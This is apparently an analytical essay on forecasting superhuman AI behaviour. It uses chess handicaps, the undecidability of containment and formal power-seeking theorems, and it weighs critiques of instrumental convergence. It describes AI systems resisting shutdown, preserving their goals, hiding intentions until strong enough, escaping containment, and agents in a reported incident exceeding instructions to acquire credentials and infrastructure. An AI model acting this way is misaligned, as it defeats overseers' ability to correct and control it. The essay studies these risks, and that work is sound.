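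Strong players misjudge these handicaps too. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2. Nakamura expected a missing rook to make much more difference, but he then lost at rook odds by 9½ to 4½. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that an engine that had given up its queen for a knight scored over 86% in its first 300 blitz games, many of them against masters. After the organiser allowed an extra second per move, Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, was the only player to finish ahead.

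Larry Kaufman, who chooses and tunes the networks for these bots, also wrote most of these reports, and a few matches cannot establish the exact value of a rook. But the main finding, that a large enough handicap offsets superhuman skill, is secure. How large it must be depends on the pace of the game, the human players, and whether anyone has prepared the engine for handicap games. The value of an advantage in resources also depends on how well its owner can use it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth around a thousand rating points to an international master but perhaps fifty to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway.

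titotal draws a hopeful conclusion about a conflict between people and a rogue AI, since people would begin with the armies, the power stations and the servers. He admits that secret information, new technology and betrayal would favour the cleverer side more than anything in chess does. One of his readers objects that the fight might never start on those terms, because a clever system would conceal its intentions until it had enough resources to win, and detecting the deceit would itself be a contest of intelligence. The objection is a strong one, but it leaves something for planners to do. They can limit a system's resources before they have any evidence of bad intentions, much as the organisers remove the rook before the first move.

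### Options the observer has not thought of

The rules of chess define every legal move, so it is easy to see what a handicap removes. Outside games, nobody has a complete list of an agent's options. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot anticipate all of its options. This is usually because the agent is more intelligent than the observer, but a program that is worse than people overall may still surprise them if it searches possibilities they find hard to think about.

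The entry describes a stronger form, in which the agent uses facts the observer doesn't know. People in the eleventh century would have understood a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces. If someone had shown them a drawing of an air conditioner, they would not have recognised it as a solution, because they knew none of the physics that makes it work. An overseer in their position could read the agent's whole plan beforehand and still not see that it would succeed.

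Noughts and crosses is a closed domain in theory, but any real game takes place in a world that allows many more moves than the game does. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that makes its circuits act as a radio, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. That is far-fetched for a program that plays noughts and crosses, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident did find some moves of this kind when they turned from their assigned tasks to an outside company.

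A security team that lists twenty ways a system could get out, and blocks all twenty, has good evidence that those twenty ways are closed but much weaker evidence that the system will stay in. The team can get stronger evidence by removing whole classes of action, for example by taking away the network connection instead of blocking particular websites, although this too depends on knowing what counts as a connection.

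### Approving a design without knowing its actions

Somebody who builds a superhuman chess program has to decide to run it without knowing what it will play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to any agent that builds a more capable successor, or rewrites its own code: it must approve the new design without knowing exactly what the successor will see, think or do. The designer can only approve a general statement, such as

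for every action a: if the successor chooses a, then a meets condition C.

For a chess program, C might be "is a legal move". The programmer can prove this without knowing which move the program will pick, by showing that it always picks from a list that contains only legal moves. "Is a good move" is much harder to prove, but Deep Blue's programmers had sound reasons to believe something close to it, because they understood how the program searched and what it was searching for. Similarly, a person who decides to think for another minute trusts the process without knowing what she will conclude.

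One reader of the entry objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, but the person would be running the program themselves, far too slowly to produce even the first move before the game ended. Developers do something similar when they run a system in a test environment before releasing it. They learn exactly what it does in the situations they try, but they still need a general argument about what it will do in other situations. Whether people can correct the successor's mistakes afterwards is a separate question that depends on the capability gap.

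### When the observer knows only part of the goal

Suppose a strong chess player is about to play a weaker one, and you are 90% sure that she wants to win. You think there is a 10% chance that someone has paid her to lose. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that there are no draws and that she is as reliable at losing on purpose as at winning. The chance that she wins is then

P(win) = 0.9 × P(success) + 0.1 × (1 − P(success))

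where P(success) comes from the Elo formula.

| Her rating lead | She gets what she wants | She wins the game |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 800 points | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.90 |

As her skill increases, the probability that she gets what she wants approaches 1, but the probability that she wins the game never rises above 0.9, because all the remaining doubt is about her goal. An analyst who learns that a system is far more capable than he thought should become more confident that it will succeed, but he has learned nothing about what its success will look like.

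The goals that an analyst has to choose between would usually lead to many of the same outcomes, unlike winning and losing, which are opposites. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system has learned to reduce waiting times, and the analyst does not know whether its goal is prompt treatment or low figures in the database. He can forecast that recorded waits will fall in either case. He can't forecast that patients will get treatment sooner, because a system that aimed for low figures could delay putting people on the list. He can't tell from the hospital's records which goal the system has if the only way to cut waits so far has been to treat people sooner.

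Some forecasts can be made even when the final goal is unknown. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the machine is for.

### Does "smarter" mean "able to do anything"?

Critics suspect that these arguments are circular. If a "superhuman optimiser" is defined as a system that gets what it wants, then the prediction that it will do so is true by definition and uninformative. Elo ratings avoid this problem because they are calculated from past games and used to predict new ones, and those predictions can be wrong. There is no comparable rating for influence over the world as a whole, so an analyst still has to compare a system with people task by task.

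titotal makes a related complaint about the argument that a sufficiently clever AI would find a plan to overcome any disadvantage in resources. The same reasoning would show that Stockfish must beat him without its queen, and it didn't. He is right that the argument proves too much. His own result also depended on the engine, however. By late 2025, Leela Chess Zero reported, a player needed to be close to international master strength just to break even in blitz against the bot that starts without a queen. So a handicap that made the game easy against one superhuman engine would probably not save the same amateur from another, at least at that pace.

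Some limits hold for every agent, however capable. No chess engine can give checkmate with a lone king, and no plan can send a signal faster than light. Prediction has limits too. As a comment on *more on predicting agents* points out, many physical systems are chaotic and become unpredictable beyond some point, whoever is predicting them. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A cleverer forecaster could use the measurements better but would still need them. Experiments can also be slow whoever runs them, as when a trial has to follow patients for five years to measure five-year survival.

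These limits protect people only from plans that run up against them. A farmer who can't predict the rain can build a greenhouse. A fast-thinking system that has to wait five years for one trial can run many trials at once, or look for an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, though that sign would be a proxy, with the usual risks. To assess a claim that a superhuman system could do something, we can ask which step would be slowest for a perfect planner. If it is thinking, superior intelligence should shorten the job a great deal. If it is growing a crop or building a factory, the job may still take months or years, and people will have some time to notice.

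### Could anyone prove that it is safe?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no computer can, in general, check whether a superhuman system's program is dangerous before anyone runs it. Their proof rests on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can solve this problem for all programs.

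Suppose there were a perfect checker that always finished and correctly reported whether running a program would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T finishes, so checking it would let us determine whether T finishes. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

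Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result about all programs to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine must be able to run any program and that its input is as complex as the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem, which is to stop the machine when it would do harm and let it act otherwise.

The proof is valid, but much of the press coverage took it to mean that safe AI is impossible. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a research centre on existential risk, replies that engineers need to check only the program they intend to run, not every possible program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Designers could also build a system that does not run arbitrary programs. Even if a system can run any program, that doesn't mean it is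 likely to. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, but we don't conclude from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

The theorem also doesn't cover a checker that may answer "I can't tell" and blocks whatever it can't prove safe, because the definition of containment requires letting every harmless program run. A checker this cautious would block many harmless programs, perhaps most of the useful ones, so the practical question is how much usefulness people would have to give up. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions with a small rate of error. But they doubt that formal verification (mathematically proving that a program behaves as specified) can help, because it works only for restricted kinds of program, and they think a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way.

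One of their illustrations is now a good test of what undecidability means in practice. A busy beaver is the program that runs longest before halting, among all those with a given number of "states" (roughly, lines of instructions) in a very simple programming language. No algorithm can find the busy beaver for every size, and in 2021 the five-state case was still open, with about 40 programs undecided. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled that case by sorting 181,385,789 five-state programs into those that halt and those that don't, and showing that the longest-running one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. General methods handled nearly all of the programs, 13 needed individual proofs, and a proof assistant, software that checks every logical step, verified the whole result.

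So a problem that no algorithm can solve in general can still have an answer in every case that someone cares about. But the five-state case took decades, and Blanchard and colleagues believe that some of the six-state programs nobody can decide are mathematically hard. Nobody designed those programs, or today's large neural networks, to be easy to check. The busy beaver result therefore supports CSER's reply, but it also suggests that checking a system after it is built will be very hard unless its designers planned for it.

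In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building systems that always finish and are made only from parts with proven properties. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always finishes because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In principle, one could then check its answer to every possible input, but an input of only 1,000 bits can take about 10³⁰¹ forms, which is far too many to check. They also suggest a filter, which needs less computation. A second program, the judge, examines each output as it appears and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. Nobody then has to predict what the network will produce, just as nobody has to predict which legal move a chess program will play.

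Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, still use the argument from undecidability to claim that perfect alignment of sufficiently general AI agents is mathematically impossible. In practice, the difficulty of defining the judge seems likely to matter sooner. The filter guarantees only that every output satisfies the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge would be the main difficulty. A chess program's judge needs only the rules of chess, but no comparable rules define "does not harm people", so a judge for that would have to use a proxy for harm.

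## Working out what it would seek whatever its final goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, serve most final goals an agent could have. If the claim is right, an analyst who doesn't know which proxy goal a system has picked up can still predict some of what it will try to do. Similarly, an engineer who doesn't know what an alien machine is for can guess that its cables carry power, because power is useful for almost any purpose.

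### The proposed means

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes his opening example, a robot built to play chess. Omohundro expects that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines and acquire resources, even though nobody programmed it to, simply because it is pursuing a goal.

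Bostrom took up the idea in the 2012 paper that set out the orthogonality thesis. He called a means convergent if having it would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means.

| Means | Why it would help | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | A machine that is off can't work on its goal | Both |
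| Keeping its present goal | A paperclip maximiser that came to dislike paperclips would make fewer | Both |
| Keeping its measure of success accurate | Tampering with the paperclip counter raises the count but makes no paperclips | Omohundro |
| Thinking better | Better plans and fewer mistakes | Both |
| Better technology | More results from the same effort | Bostrom |
| More resources | Most projects need matter, energy or money | Both |

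Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their own goals, but he made a broader claim about self-improvement. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his Self-Aware Systems website, describes any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for it to do better, so that systems become increasingly rational as they gain resources. That prediction needs much the same premises as the money-pump argument and has the same weaknesses.

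Most of these means are forms of power, in the broad sense of being able to influence what happens. Later writers have therefore asked whether most goals would lead an agent to seek power, and some have tried to prove that they would.

### One outcome against two

In the simplest case, an agent can go left, which leads to outcome A, or right, where it can then choose between B and C. The analyst knows nothing about the agent's utilities, and so treats all six possible rankings of the outcomes as equally likely. A comes first in two of them, so the probability that the agent goes right is two in three. If the right-hand branch offered ten outcomes instead of two, the probability would be ten in eleven.

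Suppose A is "switched off" and the other outcomes are things the agent could do while running. Most rankings then favour staying on, because the outcome the agent likes best is more likely to be among those it can reach while running. This holds even if the agent doesn't fear being switched off or care about having options.

The size of the advantage matters too, because a modest penalty can turn the majority that goes right into a minority. If each utility is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a single outcome is worth 0.5 on average and the better of two is worth 0.67, so going right is worth only 0.17 more on average. If going right also lowers the agent's utility by 0.3, the proportion of agents that go right falls from 67% to about 38%.

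### Shuffling the rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) extend this reasoning to larger environments, without needing a random draw. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. They take any reward function and consider the different ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. With any three different rewards, such as 5, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them to the three outcomes, and left is best only in the two where A gets the highest.

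In a bigger environment, Turner and colleagues look for a copy of one branch inside the other. The right-hand branch contains a copy of the left if relabelling some states would turn everything the agent can do on the left into something it can do on the right. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives another that makes right strictly better. So among the versions of a reward function made by shuffling its rewards between states, each one that favours left can be paired with a different one that favours right. When they write that right is optimal for "most" reward functions, they mean that at least as many of these shuffled versions favour right as favour left.

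They measure power as the average, over possible reward functions, of the best that the agent could achieve from a state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5, and a state from which it can settle in either of two places has a power of 0.67, as in the simple case.

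The result about shutdown applies to very patient agents, which care only about their average reward in the long run. Such an agent can never leave the "off" state once it enters it, but if it stays on, it can usually settle into many different long-run patterns of behaviour. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding "off". In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while avoiding it leaves thousands of long-run patterns of play within reach. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

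The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent sees the whole state of a finite world and acts perfectly, and the larger branch has to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, which irregular randomness can easily prevent. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. They also conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

In some environments, the action that leads to more power is not the best choice for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of 0.67. The first action is optimal only a third of the time, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

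### Power as a set of possible lotteries

The agents in Turner and colleagues' model add up rewards over time. Tarsney wanted a result that assumes less about goals, so he uses decision trees. At some points in the tree the agent chooses the path, at others chance determines it, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice and so gives each outcome a probability, which makes it a lottery over outcomes. The value of a position depends on which lotteries the agent can get from there, and the agent moves to the position that offers the lottery with the highest expected utility.

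To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, Tarsney draws its utility function from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes makes no difference to how likely they are.
- It is regular, so every range of possible utility functions has some chance.
- It has no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

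He calls an agent drawn this way a random agent, and asks how it would choose between two positions when one gives more power than the other. He considers four definitions of "more power". The answers hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

| The stronger position's set of lotteries | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Contains all the weaker position's lotteries and some others | More likely to take the stronger |
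| Extends beyond the weaker position's set in every direction | Certain to take the stronger |
| Would contain the weaker position's lotteries and some others if we relabelled the outcomes | At least as likely to take the stronger |
| Would extend beyond the weaker position's set in every direction if we relabelled the outcomes | More likely to take the stronger |

An invented example shows why the second definition gives certainty. In the weaker position, outcomes A, B and C each have a one-in-three chance, and the agent can't change this. In the stronger position, it can move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If its utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, the weaker position is worth 0.5, and the stronger one is worth 0.6 because the agent can move ten points from C to A. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes can make a similar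 improvement, so it prefers the stronger position. The agent in this example would even accept some risk to reach it. If the attempt has a probability p of ending in C, it is worth 0.6 × (1 − p), which is more than 0.5 as long as p is below one in six.

If the agent can only move probability from B to A, the first definition applies. Agents that prefer A to B gain from this ability. The others gain nothing and may as well choose by coin toss, so about three quarters of random agents take the stronger position.

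Relabelling makes many more positions comparable but weakens the prediction. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives the agent chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of three outcomes. Going down lets it choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The lower option has more lotteries, and if we swapped the labels of the first two outcomes, they would include the upper one. But the extra lottery only gives the agent another way to favour the second outcome. It still goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, so the odds are even.

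These results give some support to several items on the older lists. Survival rarely removes any of an agent's available lotteries, because a surviving agent could usually do nothing if it wished, which is all a destroyed agent can do. Free information doesn't remove any either, because the agent can always ignore it. Good proved a similar theorem, that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Money or computing power extends the set of available lotteries in every direction, provided that it helps with any goal, which Tarsney admits is quite an idealisation.

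### Options that power cannot rank

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. In these cases, it is possible that neither position is more powerful than the other under any of the four definitions. Tarsney proves that no measure can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to take.

His proof compares the power to veto an outcome with the power to boost one. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent with the veto rules out one and gets an equal chance of each of the other nine. An agent with the boost picks one outcome and makes it three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a 25% chance and the rest about 8% each. An agent that is easy to please assigns a utility of 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth, while one that is hard to please assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the others.

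| Agent | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. A distribution can meet Tarsney's three conditions whether it makes almost all agents easy to please or almost all hard to please. So an analyst who knows nothing about how the agent got its goals can't say which of these powers it is more likely to want.

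The difficulty largely disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent could get whatever it ranks highest, so no agent would prefer another position if it could have absolute power without giving anything up. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the lotteries over outcomes available to an agent changes its expected utility only slightly.

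Trying to gain power may still not be worth the risk. Suppose an agent that doesn't try gets one of the ten outcomes at random, while one that tries gets an outcome worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The hard-to-please agent expects 0.1 if it does nothing, so it will try whenever its chance of success is above 10%. The easy-to-please agent already expects 0.9, so it will try only if its chance is above 90%. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts much more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about agents in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to control everything. This means the capability gap affects whether a system would try to gain power, as well as whether it would succeed.

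### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to the inference in Bostrom's definition. A billion pounds would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by gathering resources first. Gallow argues that we can't assume the drawbacks of gathering resources would be small for a superintelligence, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, and we are supposed to know nothing about what it wants.

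Gallow then draws an agent's desires at random and asks what it would do. In a single decision, the agent is as likely to prefer any act to any other as the reverse. Tarsney, by contrast, finds that some choices are certain. The results differ because Gallow lets an agent care about how it reaches an outcome, so "rich by theft" and "rich by work" are different outcomes. Two acts then never share an outcome, and neither act's set of lotteries can contain the other's. Tarsney accepts that no choice would be certain if agents might have such preferences. He thinks the weaker results would probably still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it.

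Gallow finds three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance, which the agent is somewhat more likely to pick when it has several acts to choose from. An act with many possible results is valued at an average of their utilities, and that average is seldom extreme enough to be the highest. In one illustration with three acts, the agent's probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

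The agent is also biased towards keeping its own desires. Suppose it will later choose between a and b, and would choose a if its desires changed. If it keeps its present desires, it can choose whichever it now prefers. As in the simplest case, it is comparing two outcomes with one, so if all the utilities come from the same bell curve, it keeps its desires two times in three. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

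The third bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later. If an agent sees a different prize each day and the game ends when it takes one, it will probably pass up the first prize. With five prizes, the chance that the first is its favourite is only one in five.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. A random agent is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. This doesn't conflict with the theorems, which are about what an agent can still bring about. Survival matters in them only because an agent usually has more options alive than dead, and in Gallow's game the safe option leaves it with none. An analyst should therefore look at the options each choice leaves the agent, rather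 than assume that it wants to live.

One reply to Gallow is that an agent can be equally likely to choose each of its plans and still be very likely to take a particular first step. If it has a hundred equally likely plans and ninety begin with buying tools, it is 90% likely to start that way. But longer plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. Asked about such a case, Gallow replied that the two biases work in opposite directions and that he had no idea which would be stronger.

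A more serious weakness of Gallow's random draw is that it assumes learning how much an agent likes one outcome reveals nothing about how much it likes another. A real paperclip maximiser would value two worlds with equal numbers of paperclips equally, however else they differed. Turner and colleagues' shuffling and Tarsney's symmetry condition also remove this sort of pattern. All three results therefore describe goals far more arbitrary than designers are likely to produce.

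The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a different problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. An argument that resources promote most goals needs an account of what promoting a goal means. Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and accounts based on fit, and argues that neither kind supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence. The informal argument does face this problem. For example, somebody who needs ten buckets gains nothing from an eleventh, so "resources raise the chance of success" can be true of the first ten and false of the next.

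The formal results mostly avoid this problem because they compare expected utilities directly and never use the idea of promotion. But they assume an agent that maximises expected utility, so an analyst who isn't willing to assume that about a system still has to answer Sharadin.

### How much power would it seek?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (David Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that certain means would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those means. The third, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, for example, but hardly anyone seeks to rule the world, and few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people,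 fairness and the law.

The usual informal argument is that developers will build misaligned agents, whose goals differ from what people want, and that these agents will seek power. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be minor, as in a system that slightly overvalues green tea. The argument needs a system that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or one that values something else so much that it outweighs everything. He doubts that training mistakes would produce values this extreme. He told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

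This is decent evidence that the model understood the request better than old stories about literal-minded machines would suggest. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do over a long task, since many of the Hugging Face agents knowingly exceeded their instructions. But nothing they did came close to disempowering humanity, so the incident doesn't establish Thorstad's third claim either.

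The first of Thorstad's three objections to the formal argument is that Turner and colleagues prove something about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs agents that pursue vast power. In their sense, power is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that in order to save the whales. He is right, because Turner and colleagues left the step from keeping options open to taking resources from people as a conjecture. Tarsney points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends are ordering pizza and would all go along with any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

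His second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. In it, designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Since Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, the theorem now implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either this change easily solves the shutdown problem, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

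The simple case shows how effective this objection is. With one "off" outcome and two "on" outcomes, the agent stays on two times in three. If the designers split "off" into ten kinds of sheep-counting, it chooses "off" ten times in twelve, although nothing important about the machine has changed. Tarsney's first definition of power is less sensitive to this kind of split. If the agent can enter Dreamland whenever it likes, staying out for now closes off nothing. Two agents in twelve then strictly prefer to stay out and the other ten are indifferent, so if those ten toss coins, about 58% stay out. The incentive still favours staying out, but the size of the majority depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes.

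Thorstad's third objection is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't tell us how the agent will behave. He would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. We can imagine a set of values with those two preferences swapped, but that doesn't mean he might easily have had those values, and listing more crimes he could commit against her doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, a developer doesn't choose a system's goal at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power in harmful ways.

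This seems to me the most damaging of the three objections, because it also applies to Tarsney's random agents. Some later work partly answers it. As Clark reports, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered only goals compatible with an agent's training, and argued that an agent that learns one of these is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result is also theoretical rather than experimental. It still assumes that the agent learns some definite goal, and it depends on which goals training leaves possible.

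So Thorstad shows that neither kind of argument establishes that most agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, but he doesn't show that they wouldn't. Tarsney, who doesn't claim that future systems will have random goals, remarks that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Looking for convergence in language models

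Clark describes tools that measure incentives to seek power in small simulated grids, where the whole environment is known. He writes that it is an open question whether today's most capable trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

The Hugging Face incident provides some rougher evidence about instrumental behaviour. About two thirds of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials. Credentials are an example of a convergent means, since they are useful for almost any goal on a computer network. But the agents probably all wanted much the same thing, a passing mark, and they were reading each other's messages, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether agents with different final goals would seek the same means.

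A better experiment would give copies of one model many unrelated goals in the same environment, keep the copies apart, and count how often they take extra access when it is offered. It would also need a control in which the extra access is useless for the assigned goal. If the copies took the access equally often in both conditions, they would be acting from habit, perhaps one learned from training tasks in which more access usually helped. If copies with many different goals took it mainly when it was useful, that would be evidence of instrumental convergence.

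### From an incentive to a forecast

Clark concedes to Gallow that an argument which gives the direction of an effect without its size supports a claim about an incentive, but not a prediction. This is a sensible rule for analysts. The hospital scheduling system, for example, might have the goal of prompt treatment or of low figures in the database. More control over who goes on the waiting list, and when, would help with either goal, so an analyst can say that the system has an incentive to gain that control without deciding which goal it has.

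To forecast that it will try, he needs several further premises, each with its own evidence:

- The system chooses actions for their effects on waiting times, rather than repeating habits from training.
- It has some way of gaining more control and is able to find it.
- By its own utilities, the gain is worth the effort and the risk of failure.
- It has no aversion to exceeding its authority that is strong enough to outweigh the gain.

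To forecast serious harm, the analyst would also have to argue that the system would seek a great deal of control, that people would lose what it gains, and that it would use the control badly. The last claim may not hold, since a system whose goal is to treat patients promptly might run the waiting list better than the staff do.

Some of these premises are easier to change than others. The hospital may not be able to find out what the system's goal is, but it can refuse the system permission to edit the list. Clark distinguishes an incentive, where some action would bring a net gain, from a "regret", where no such action is available. If the restriction holds, the system has only a regret, because it would do better with control of the list but has no way to get it.

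## Checking whether a small error in the goal stays small

If the hospital doesn't let its scheduling system edit the waiting list, it also limits the harm that an error in the system's goal can do. The system then has to get people treated to lower the recorded waits, whether it aims for prompt treatment or for low figures. If the system could edit the list, the same error could seriously harm patients.

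An analyst who hears that a goal is "almost right" needs to know in what sense the error is small. The goal might misjudge every available policy only slightly, misjudge only a few outcomes, or leave out only one of the things people care about. These errors are easy to confuse but have very different consequences.

### A little wrong about every policy

Suppose that, for every policy the system could choose, the expected value under the proxy goal is within e of the expected value under the true goal. Then optimising the proxy loses at most 2e, however strong the optimiser is. To prove this, let a be the policy that the proxy ranks highest and b the policy that is really best:

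- True(a) ≥ Proxy(a) − e, because the two goals differ by at most e on a.
- Proxy(a) ≥ Proxy(b), because the proxy ranks a highest.
- Proxy(b) ≥ True(b) − e, because the two goals differ by at most e on b.

If the proxy is never off by more than e, then True(a) ≥ True(b) − 2e, where a is the policy the proxy rates highest and b is the best policy. For example, suppose the hospital rates policies from 0 to 100 and the proxy is never more than 3 points off. If the best policy is worth 70 and the proxy rates it at 67, the system may prefer a policy worth 64.1 that the proxy rates at 67.1. That choice loses 5.9 points, just under the maximum possible loss of 6.

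The two goals must be on the same scale for this comparison, since the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. An error that is the same for all policies does no harm. If the proxy overrates every policy by 20 points, the system makes the same choices as it would without the error.

The proof also shows that the loss is at most the amount by which the proxy underrates the best policy, plus the amount by which it overrates the policy the optimiser selects. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a more general bound, in which underrating does little damage as long as the proxy doesn't underrate at least one near-optimal policy by much. Overrating is more dangerous because the optimiser selects for high scores, which a policy can get by being good or by being overrated. Auction winners often overpay for a similar reason.

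So a small average error does not guarantee the 2e bound. If a proxy scores a million policies almost correctly and one far too high, its average error is tiny, but a strong optimiser will choose the overrated policy if it has the highest score.

### Right about most outcomes

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a railway junction. Two trains approach, and an agent controls two switches that determine whether each train goes straight on or turns. An unnecessary turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

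| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is exactly right about three outcomes in four. We can model increasing optimisation pressure with the Boltzmann rule, the same kind of rule that described the mouse's choices. It makes each outcome's probability proportional to exp(k × agent's value), so a higher k means more pressure.

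| Optimisation pressure k | Chance of a crash | Average human value | Average if the agent had the right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

The 2e bound is useless here because the goals differ by 1.0 on the crash, so the bound allows a loss of 2.0 on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1. It would be useful if a mechanical lock kept the chance of a crash below 1% whatever the agent did. The same misjudgement could then change a policy's expected value by at most 0.01, and the agent could lose at most 0.02.

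A large error can also stay hidden. If the agent valued the crash at 0.85 instead of 1.0, it would still be badly wrong, but under strong pressure it would send both trains straight on. If engineers then closed the straight track for train 1, the crash would become the remaining outcome it valued most.

Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test of the agent's goal must be to exclude a catastrophic proxy, meaning one that drives the true goal to its worst value when optimised without limit. Under their definition, this must happen for every method of optimisation and every starting point. They suppose that researchers can guarantee that the agent's goal disagrees with the human one on at most a fixed proportion of outcomes.

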